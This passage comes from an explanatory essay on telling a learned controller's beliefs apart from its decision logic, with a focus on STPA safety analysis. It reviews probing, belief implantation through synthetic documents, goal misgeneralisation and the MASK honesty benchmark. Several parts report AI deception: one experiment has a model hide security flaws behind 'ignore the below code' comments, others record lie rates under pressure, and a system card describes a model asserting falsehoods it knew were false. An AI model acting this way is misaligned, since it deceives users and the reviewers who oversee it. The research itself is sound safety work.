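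Beckmann and colleagues tested this diagnosis by strengthening the correct position signal after every move. The share of ordinary test journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their detour test, successful journeys rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the diagnosis. But the last two figures are still well short of perfect, so either the repair was crude or something else was also wrong.

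Both diagnoses put the flaw in the process model, but they lead to different repairs, and behaviour alone had suggested the wrong one. Developers should correct the network's training on the streets if it has false knowledge of them, or train it on more long journeys if it loses track of its position on those.

For the networks trained on shortest routes, the original criticism holds up much better. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard in one network and 17.1% in the other, and few of their position edits worked reliably. Yet Vafa and colleagues had found that the first network chose the true shortest route 97% of the time. A controller can evidently perform very well in familiar conditions without a faithful map, and its training data strongly affects whether it acquires one.

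Even in the random-walk network, beliefs are not fully separate from the actions they lead to. Beckmann and colleagues could read exactly which turns are legal at an intersection from its activation pattern alone in 99.4% of cases. Intersections with the same legal turns also have similar patterns, so a taxi that is slightly lost will often still make a legal turn. But the same activations represent both where the taxi is and what it may do next, so editing the first also edits the second. A separate signal tracks the direction of the destination and influences which legal turn the network chooses.

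### Accurate predictions without the expected laws

Moving a taxi on a fixed map does not change the map. Whether networks learn general knowledge of how a process works, in a form that they can apply to new problems, is a harder question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied it with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 would mean no error at all.)

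Newton's law gives the gravitational force between a sun and a planet as F = G × m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned this law, it should have needed only a little more training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on forces, then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

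The test may be somewhat unfair because the transformer received only the planets' paths, which held little evidence about their masses, one of the quantities in the formula. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. But this can't fully explain the result, because three of the five recovered formulas did not include distance, which could be calculated from the positions.

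Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on small sets of these labels, and checked whether different games that reach the same board received the same answer. A transformer already trained to play scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with no previous training scored 0.71, so learning to play had not improved consistency. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted boards often had some wrong squares but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to have learned enough about the board to play legally.

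This is compatible with the success of Li and colleagues' edits, because a network can use an internal board to find legal moves even if further training on a different task does not use that board. If engineers correct a controller with a small amount of new data, it therefore may not apply the correction everywhere the same facts matter.

A more radical suggestion is that such networks contain many local rules instead of one coherent model. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" inside networks, one by jylin04 and colleagues on Othello and one by Nikankin and colleagues on mathematical tasks. In Othello, one such rule might be that if a player has just moved to C4 and the disc at C5 belonged to the opponent, it probably now belongs to the player. With enough such rules, a network could be right nearly all the time.

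A network that uses local rules could still have an internal board. The rules could fill in the squares together, and later layers could then use the result. U, the step that updates beliefs, would then be a collection of separate rules, but there would still be an m for researchers to read and edit. Repairing U would be difficult, because an engineer who corrected one false rule could not assume that the others were free of the same mistake.

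### Teaching a language model something false

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, changed language models' lasting knowledge by training them on invented documents. They started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on them. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across a wide range of contexts. This criterion is a test of descriptive separation.

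In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The first test was whether the claims carried over to other tasks. A model trained on the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The questions did not mention the claim. Except for the most absurd claims, the models usually applied what they had been trained on. One model, trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

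Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as the same number of varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the claim was only indirectly relevant. Developers who test a correction by asking about it directly could therefore overestimate how widely the network applies it.

The models also tended to keep believing the plausible claims when challenged. Belief fell only slightly when Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. When a second model argued against a claim over four turns of conversation, the models often defended the claim. Writing a claim into the prompt could also make a model use it in other tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

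Inside the models, probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter test on a smaller, 8-billion-weight model searched for any linear pattern that would distinguish the false claims. It detected most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents.

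This is a looser kind of causal separation than in Othello, where Li and colleagues could list the exact moves that should follow from an edit. Here, another language model judged whether an answer fitted the false claim better than the true one. The systems are much larger, however. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as strong in bigger models, across open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and that the method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

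One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to changing a belief without changing the goal. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, then trained it to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model kept hiding flaws and occasionally added these comments, as one would expect from a system with that goal and belief. However, stating the false claim in the prompt also produced this effect.

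There is little sign that these beliefs have a location of their own. Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which rewrites particular weights to link a subject to a new fact, but it performed poorly. It often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. This may be partly because a detailed story is hard to reduce to single-sentence edits. Training on documents is more practical because it does not require knowing where the old belief was, but it leaves the researchers unable to locate what they changed.

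### What else changes

If an engineer corrects a belief, the rest of the controller should stay as it was. By this standard, training on documents has mixed results. Wang and colleagues report that it had little effect on general ability. But Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, their models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, cited the drug's supposed success as an example when asked how the US drug regulator usually assesses treatments for rare neurological diseases.

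The training had altered the models' activations even on text unrelated to the claim. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that narrow fine-tuning generally has this effect, and that simple tools can identify the subject of the training from the altered activations. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by mixing in ordinary web text and starting every synthetic document with a special marker, so that the models learned to raise the subject mainly when the marker was present. An engineer who trained a car on thousands of icy roads might similarly find that it predicted ice in the wrong places.

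Changing one belief is also difficult because some related beliefs should change with it and others should not. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track both kinds. In a model with 3 billion weights, the beliefs that should have changed moved in the expected direction, but beliefs that should have stayed the same also moved. A model with 8 billion weights better preserved the beliefs that should not change, but did not always update those that should. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that changes to political opinions also spread. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but their behaviour on a gender-bias task still changed.

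A model also does not always have a single belief to edit. Wang and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely, it chose the true one. The model that added "ignore" comments to its code likewise judged the claim about reviewers to be false when asked to consider it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. The same problem arose with the two faulty cars, where engineers had to assume that one estimate controlled both braking and saving video clips. An analyst who asks a model what it believes may therefore learn nothing about the belief it acts on.

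*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a way to make a model's beliefs easier to change by moving them out of the weights. Researchers train the model on synthetic documents about many claims, and each document starts with a marked block containing the relevant claim. They can then write a new claim in the block, and the model will tend to treat it as true. The weights store the general tendency to believe what is in the block, while the particular belief comes from the input and is present only in the activations. These beliefs were stronger than those from an ordinary prompt, but sustained argument changed them more easily than beliefs trained into the weights one at a time.

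## Experiments that look for decision logic apart from beliefs

Editing a belief tests one half of causal separation, which is whether A responds to a changed m as it always has. The other half is whether engineers can change A and leave m alone. For example, if they wanted a trained Autobrake to brake harder, they would want it to still detect touchdown exactly as before. Researchers have attempted this less often, and some experiments that appear to be about a network's goals may be about its beliefs.

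### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a controller remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, looks like a pure flaw in decision logic. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

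In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's behaviour can't show whether the flaw is in its control algorithm or its process model. The agent might understand the level but have the wrong goal, which would be a control algorithm flaw, or it might falsely believe that the reward lies at the right-hand end, as it did in every training level. It would run to the right in either case, and it has no second task that depends on the same belief. Langosco and colleagues allow for the false-belief reading, since they say that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. Misunderstanding the reward function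 sounds like a process model flaw.

Another of their games has the same ambiguity. The agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have learned to value keys for themselves, or it may have been acting sensibly on an outdated assumption that keys are scarce.

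Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not distinguish these explanations either. It compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some goal, or that it is following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The definition therefore separates competent failures from incompetent ones, but an agent could walk to the old location either because it wanted to reach that location or because it wanted to reach the goal and was wrong about where the goal was.

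The CoinRun agent's internals offer better evidence. Its network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. If any part of the network represents a belief about where reward lies, it is probably the critic. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent acting on that estimate should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's false belief therefore doesn't explain what the actor did. The actor may have had a different belief, or just a habit of moving right.

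*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent's process model is incomplete and its decision rule does not refer to coins, so the agent is neither rejecting a coin it sees nor mistaken about where the coin is.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then cope with coins anywhere. These fixes don't show what was wrong, because the new levels reward the network both for detecting the coin and for heading towards it.

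### Moving a target inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

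The researchers first described this choice from the agent's behavior alone, using three distances to predict which route it would take in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that chose only by path length would ignore straight-line distance, so this one seems to go to the cheese partly because it is close on the screen. This partly describes a decision rule, given the cheese's location.

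They then examined a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese's position. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to draw the agent to the matching part of the maze.

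Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but in STAMP's terms the edit looks more like a change of belief. The agent behaved as though the cheese had moved, and it sometimes ignored the false location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Its rule for choosing between the cheese and the corner seems unchanged. This reading is uncertain, because the network used the cheese's location only to decide where to go. The same activation could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", and training did not require the network to distinguish them.

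The edits also left some of the network's information about the cheese's location unchanged. On a 0-to-1 scale of how directly the agent headed to the chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track its location too. To change the decision rule, the researchers would have had to leave this information alone and alter how strongly nearby cheese influences the agent compared with the corner.

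### Changing a plan in Sokoban

A plan is closer to decision logic than the location of the cheese is. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers did not give it a separate model of the game.

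For each square, linear probes could predict from the activations whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, which suggests that it was using the time to plan.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the activation pattern for "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, for edits to each of the network's three layers. They tested each type of edit on 200 levels.

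| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent could see the true board throughout, so its information about the walls and boxes need not have changed. This makes the experiment a better candidate than the maze edit for a case where the decision changed while beliefs stayed fixed. However, an agent that came to believe the short route was blocked would also take the long one, so success on this measure doesn't prove that its beliefs stayed fixed. Bush and colleagues also changed only the agent's plan, which is a product of its decision logic, and left the logic itself the same.

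Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network of the same design and found 59 channels that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Edits to the plans for boxes made the agent take a different action 86.3% of the time. Edits to channels that hold only the next move did so 99.7% of the time, but what these channels hold is barely distinct from the action itself.

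They also traced how the weights build a plan. Small grids of weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase dead ends. These weights encode which square a push in each direction leads to. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the agent prefers to turn only when it can't continue. The same weights therefore encode both a belief about how the game works and a preference among routes.

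Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to change how the network plans. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its long routes were unstable on much larger ones. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. This is about as close as these experiments come to editing decision logic alone, because the multiplication changes how far a plan can reach but not the destination of each push. However, it scales all of these weights equally. To remove the preference for going straight, an engineer would have to change some of them relative to others without disturbing what they encode about the effects of a push.

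### Error and misreporting in language models

Researchers can ask a language model about a belief directly and then check whether its other statements match. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score false beliefs and lies separately. Each of its 1,500 test cases includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A second language model extracts the answers, and a program compares them.

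Let T be the truth, B the model's belief and S its statement under pressure. The belief is inaccurate if B differs from T, and the statement counts as a lie if S differs from B. One of the test facts is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Four possible results, with invented wrong answers, are:

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer under pressure (S) | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Accurate | Honest |
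| 11.4% | 4% | Accurate | Lie |
| 9% | 9% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| 9% | 11.4% | Inaccurate | Lie |

The last model's statement is true by accident, so an observer who checked only the statement would find nothing wrong. In STAMP's terms, an inaccurate belief is a flaw in the process model, while a lie comes from how the network uses its belief.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Ren and colleagues also measured how much each model valued honesty, using its choices between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less. This is good evidence for descriptive separation, because a preference measured in one set of choices helped predict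 whether models lied about their beliefs in another.

Researchers can also change how often a model lies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) added patterns associated with honesty to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The model's score on MASK rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. Steering may have changed the decision logic and left the beliefs alone, but the score measures agreement between statements and beliefs, so it would also rise if steering changed the beliefs to match the statements. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the neutral answers stayed the same after steering.

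MASK relies on the model holding the same belief under pressure as when it answers a neutral question. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case where a prompt apparently changed a belief without offering evidence. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think its belief about its identity had changed. If they are right, a denial that it was Gemini would be an honest mistake, but MASK's method would count it as a lie.

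Role-play causes the opposite problem, because the model may not be asserting anything. One MASK prompt casts the model as a guard hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and expression. Newer models generally found MASK's scenarios unconvincing, and when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith's team doesn't think this settles whether Gemini was lying or writing fiction.

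Sometimes a model says something false because it was instructed to. Scale Labs reports that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories directly request the falsehood, as do about half of those on disinformation. What counts as a statement is also disputed. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated lie detector on prompts that instruct a model to continue a user's text. In 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms, the model had continued a draft that already contained the false claim, such as that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. The detector counted this as asserting the claim, while MASK's judge found no commitment either way. MASK does not count evasive answers as lies, so a model that always avoided the question would get a perfect honesty score.

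These choices strongly affect the results for recent models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected version of the test that does not count obvious role-play as lying, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Part of the drop from Grok 2's 63% may be real, but the scoring rules are too different to say how much.

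Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a failure that fits STAMP's two categories well, because the model's beliefs were correct and the fault was in what it was willing to say. The model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, since it more often obeyed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless.

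The same document also describes motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches conclusions that suit its task and would reach different ones if the task changed. For example, a model might conclude that its surroundings are simulated and then act carelessly. Mythos 5.1 did this less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5. An investigator would find a false belief and might try to correct it by improving the model's evidence, although the model's goal of finishing the task had produced the belief. A neutral question could also elicit a different belief from the one the model acts on, because the question removes the motive.

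### Controllers with a separate planner

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by building the separation in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it using a hand-written search procedure. One neural network turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and reward for any action, and a third estimates how good a state is and which actions look promising. The search tries many sequences of actions inside the model before MuZero makes a real move.

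In simplified form, the search next explores the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far for action a, and P(a) is the network's initial estimate of how promising that action is. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the total number of tries, and c controls how much the search explores. Engineers can change c, allow more tries or replace the whole procedure without changing any weight in the learned model, so the part of the decision logic that people wrote is causally separate from the model.

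Much of the decision logic is learned, however. P(a) and the estimates behind Q(a) come from networks that use the same internal state as the model, and MuZero trains all of these together. The 2019 paper presents training them together as an advantage, and calls a strict division between learning a representation, learning a model and planning "potentially problematic" because the agent then can't adapt its model to planning.

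*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and better choices of action, without having to reconstruct what the agent observes. The aim is value equivalence, meaning that planning in the model gives the same results as planning in the real environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's training in these terms.

A model can meet this standard and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a car faces a 3% chance of hitting debris and a 1% chance of hitting a parked vehicle, each with a penalty of 100. Driving on has a value of −3 − 1 = −4 and braking has a value of −5, so the car should drive on. A model that predicts a 4% chance of debris and no parked vehicles also gives −4 for driving on, so its error doesn't affect the car's choice. If the developers later raise the penalty for hitting a vehicle to 300, the true value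 of driving on falls to −3 − 3 = −6, and the car should brake. The model still gives −4, so the car drives on. Although the developers changed only the values, they would also have to repair the process model.

The learned parts can also compensate for one another. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that MuZero's learned guesses about promising actions indirectly account for the model's uncertainty during the search. If engineers replaced those guesses but kept the same model, the search might explore actions whose results the model predicts poorly.

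The more training focuses on the final decision, the less an analyst can treat the learned model as a process model, a set of beliefs to check against the world. According to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the standard approach trains a model to predict the environment's next state. Engineers can compare these predictions with recordings, much as they can check the list of objects in a modular self-driving car. MuZero's model learns whatever helps it predict values and rewards after the sequences of actions in its training data. Value iteration networks, an earlier design, train the model and planner together to give the right action or value, so the model may capture only what matters for the best choice.

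Good performance does not always require a separate planner. Bush and colleagues note that agents of the type they studied outperform MuZero at Sokoban, so developers who care only about results may have little reason to keep the control algorithm separate from the process model.

### Why decision rules are harder to isolate

Researchers have edited beliefs about the present state in networks trained on Othello and taxi journeys, and apparently in the maze network too, with largely predictable effects. They have had far fewer successes editing learned decision rules. Rescaling weights in the Sokoban network is the clearest example, and honesty steering is a looser one. Most of the other edits changed a plan or a target.

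Part of the reason is the tools. To train a probe, researchers need a correct label for each moment, which a game or map readily supplies, such as whether a square is black or which intersection the taxi is at. A decision rule has no such label because researchers can see it only in how choices vary across many situations. It also lies mainly in the weights, which are harder to edit precisely than activations, but so does lasting knowledge of how the world works. The contrast between beliefs and decision logic is therefore partly one between what a network computes at each moment and what it has permanently learned.

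Better tools would not remove the whole difference, though. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the relevant weights in their Sokoban network, and they found that the same weights encoded both a fact about the game and a preference among routes. MuZero's designers deliberately let the needs of planning shape its model. Researchers could measure how common such mixing is by training copies of one network on the same levels with different rewards. If the copies came to prefer different routes, researchers could identify the weights that differ and try transferring them from one copy to another. A transfer that changed the preference but not the predicted effects of each move would be strong evidence of a separate decision rule.

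## What analysts have done with the two categories when applying STPA to learned controllers

Safety engineers who apply STPA to a learned controller have to explain why it might issue an unsafe command, without waiting for researchers to isolate the network's decision rule. Under STPA, they are supposed to look for causes in the controller's control algorithm and process model. Few published analyses use both categories for the network itself. The others treat the network as a black box, look for causes in its development, or apply the categories to the people in charge of it.

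### One box for the whole network

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, selected from 144 search results, that applied STPA to machine learning, robots and other autonomous systems. Self-driving cars were the most common subject. None of the papers modelled anything smaller than a whole hardware or software component, so a network could appear in a control structure only as a single box. Only two covered how developers built the system as well as how it operated.

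An analysis at this level can still be thorough about everything around the network. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) studied a hypothetical flight test in which a network flies one aircraft into formation with another flown by a human. A conventional program, the run-time assurance filter, checks the network's commands and corrects any that would bring the aircraft too close together or take them out of the permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

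Hobbs and colleagues introduce both of STAMP's categories, suggesting that in a traditional controller the process model might be some form of estimation and the control algorithm any standard controller design. They apply neither category to the network. The only cause they list for an unsafe command from the network is that it was trained without considering safety constraints. They list nine causes for an unsafe command from the filter, including false position reports, an error in the manually entered separation distance, and mismatched units.

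The network surely has at least as many ways to go wrong as the filter. The analysts could say more about the filter because engineers had decided what it should do and take into account. For example, the filter's process model omits jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the filter might steer the other aircraft into it. The analysts had no comparable statement of what the network would take into account.

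The filter also makes the cause of a bad network command less urgent. It sends whichever command is closest to the network's own while staying within written limits. Suppose h is the distance between the aircraft, in feet, beyond the required minimum, and u is the speed at which they approach each other, in feet per second. A simple limit of this kind is

u ≤ 0.1 × h.

With 100 feet to spare, the aircraft may close at up to 10 feet per second. The filter passes a network command of 6 feet per second unchanged and reduces a command of 15 to 10. It makes the same correction whether the network commanded 15 because it estimated the distance incorrectly or because it gave too much weight to joining the formation quickly.

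However, the network and the filter receive the same position reports. If a report gives 100 feet to spare when there are only 50, the filter will allow 10 feet per second instead of the correct 5. Hobbs and colleagues list such errors under the airframe, which in their diagram includes the sensors and the software that estimates the aircraft's position. Part of the process model is therefore outside the network, where engineers can check it, but the network still contains what it has learned about how aircraft move, and the analysis lists no cause that refers to this.

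The filter also does not enforce what Hobbs and colleagues call soft safety constraints, such as staying where the safety pilot can see the lead aircraft. Meeting these constraints depends on the network's training and on the pilot. The control structure includes a signal from the network that gives the pilot an "explanation of plan", but this assumes that the network has a plan someone can read.

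Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also do not look inside the model when they analyze a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They treat the language model as inherently unreliable and ask what safeguards should surround it. With help from GPT-4o, they generated 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of stakeholders and merged them into 50. But the unsafe control actions whose causes they trace are those of the data scientists who change the model or its prompts. One possible cause is that the data scientists trust a new version too much, which is a flaw in their own process model and not in the chatbot.

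### DeepSTPA's loops for training and layers

Qi and colleagues argue that watching a network in operation is not enough to find the root causes of its failures, which may lie in its data, training or architecture. Their extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into layers and treats each layer as an element that can go wrong.

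They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q value, described earlier, of each possible action. The unsafe control actions they identify include the following.

| Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | Preparing the training environment |
| The hyperparameters (settings that govern training) are wrong | Training |
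| The network does not provide the correct braking signal | Operation |
| The kernel or stride is too large, so the layer extracts too little information | Convolutional layer |
| The network's highest estimated Q value differs from the actual highest | Choice of action |

The third is the kind ordinary STPA would find. The last two are meant to explain it. One is a flaw in perception and the next is a flaw in choice, so at first sight they match STAMP's two categories.

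A convolutional layer processes an image by moving a small window, the kernel, across it. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves each time. If the window is 8 pixels wide and the stride is 16, the layer reads pixels 1 to 8, then 17 to 24, and so on. A distant pedestrian at pixels 10 to 15 does not affect the output, and no later layer can recover the missing information. The car then has no representation of the pedestrian, so this is a process model flaw.

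A layer whose stride makes it lose information is a special case, since the developers chose that stride. When the image does get through, the layer's position in the network is weak evidence of whether an error concerns beliefs or decisions. Training may have caused even an early layer to discard details that did not affect the reward. A layer also need not have only one role in STAMP's terms. In the experiments on Othello, Li and colleagues had to edit the network's representation of the board at every layer from the fourth onwards, and in the Sokoban network the same weights held both a fact about the game and a preference among routes.

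The error lies in the Q values, which combine predictions with judgements of worth. It looks like a decision flaw because it affects which action the network selects, but selecting the highest value is trivial. The error's meaning depends on the "actual" value the Q values are compared with, which Qi and colleagues leave undefined.

Of the two faulty braking simulators described earlier, one made pedestrians step out too rarely (4% instead of 10%) and the other made the collision penalty too small (40 instead of 100), but both produced a controller that valued driving on at −4. Each controller's estimates were exactly right for its own simulator, so comparing them with that simulator's results would reveal no error.

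The engineers could instead compare the estimates with real traffic, scored by the penalty the developers wrote down. For the first controller, the actual value of driving on is −0.1 × 100 = −10, so its estimate of −4 is wrong. For the second, the actual value is −0.1 × 40 = −4, which matches its estimate, so the engineers would find the flaw only by examining the reward function. On this reading, a gap between estimated and actual Q values can reveal a false belief, while a bad reward function is a separate unsafe control action. This is close to STAMP's distinction, although a gap could also mean that training stopped too soon.

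DeepSTPA's gain therefore comes more from the development loops than from the layers. The weights combine the effects of the reward function and the simulated traffic, but developers write the two separately, and an analyst can check each on its own. This does not settle whether a poor reward function counts as a design flaw.

The repairs are less helpful. For the error in Q values, Qi and colleagues suggest four possible causes and a remedy for each:

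| Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The network copes poorly with new situations | Add varied training data |
| It must balance trying new actions against using known ones | Use a standard rule for mixing the two |
| It learns too little from each example | Replay past experiences during training |
| Rewards are too rare | Add intermediate rewards |

These are standard techniques, and the control structure for this system already includes a replay buffer and a policy for trying new actions. The developers couldn't use any of them to determine whether the car misjudges pedestrians or gives too little weight to avoiding them. Two of the unsafe control actions describe persistent faults in the network rather than commands that are dangerous in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas would treat these faults as causes and leave them until the fourth step.

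Qi and colleagues rate their method, DeepSTPA, as comprehensive at finding hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as partial, but concede that DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They assigned the ratings themselves, comparing DeepSTPA with an earlier team's analysis of an emergency braking system. An analysis with more loops will list more possible faults, so the comparison doesn't show that developers who used DeepSTPA would build a safer car.

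### Mission phases instead of a control structure

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) designed *RL-STPA* for learned systems that "cannot be decomposed into control elements", so they don't look for parts inside the controller. Their method divides the mission into phases instead of dividing the control structure, and relies on experiments to find out when the network fails in each phase.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has GPS, motion sensors and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within half a metre of its target. The researchers trained one policy for the whole mission over 20 million time steps, then identified three phases: navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to fly around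 an obstacle to reach a target on the far side.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
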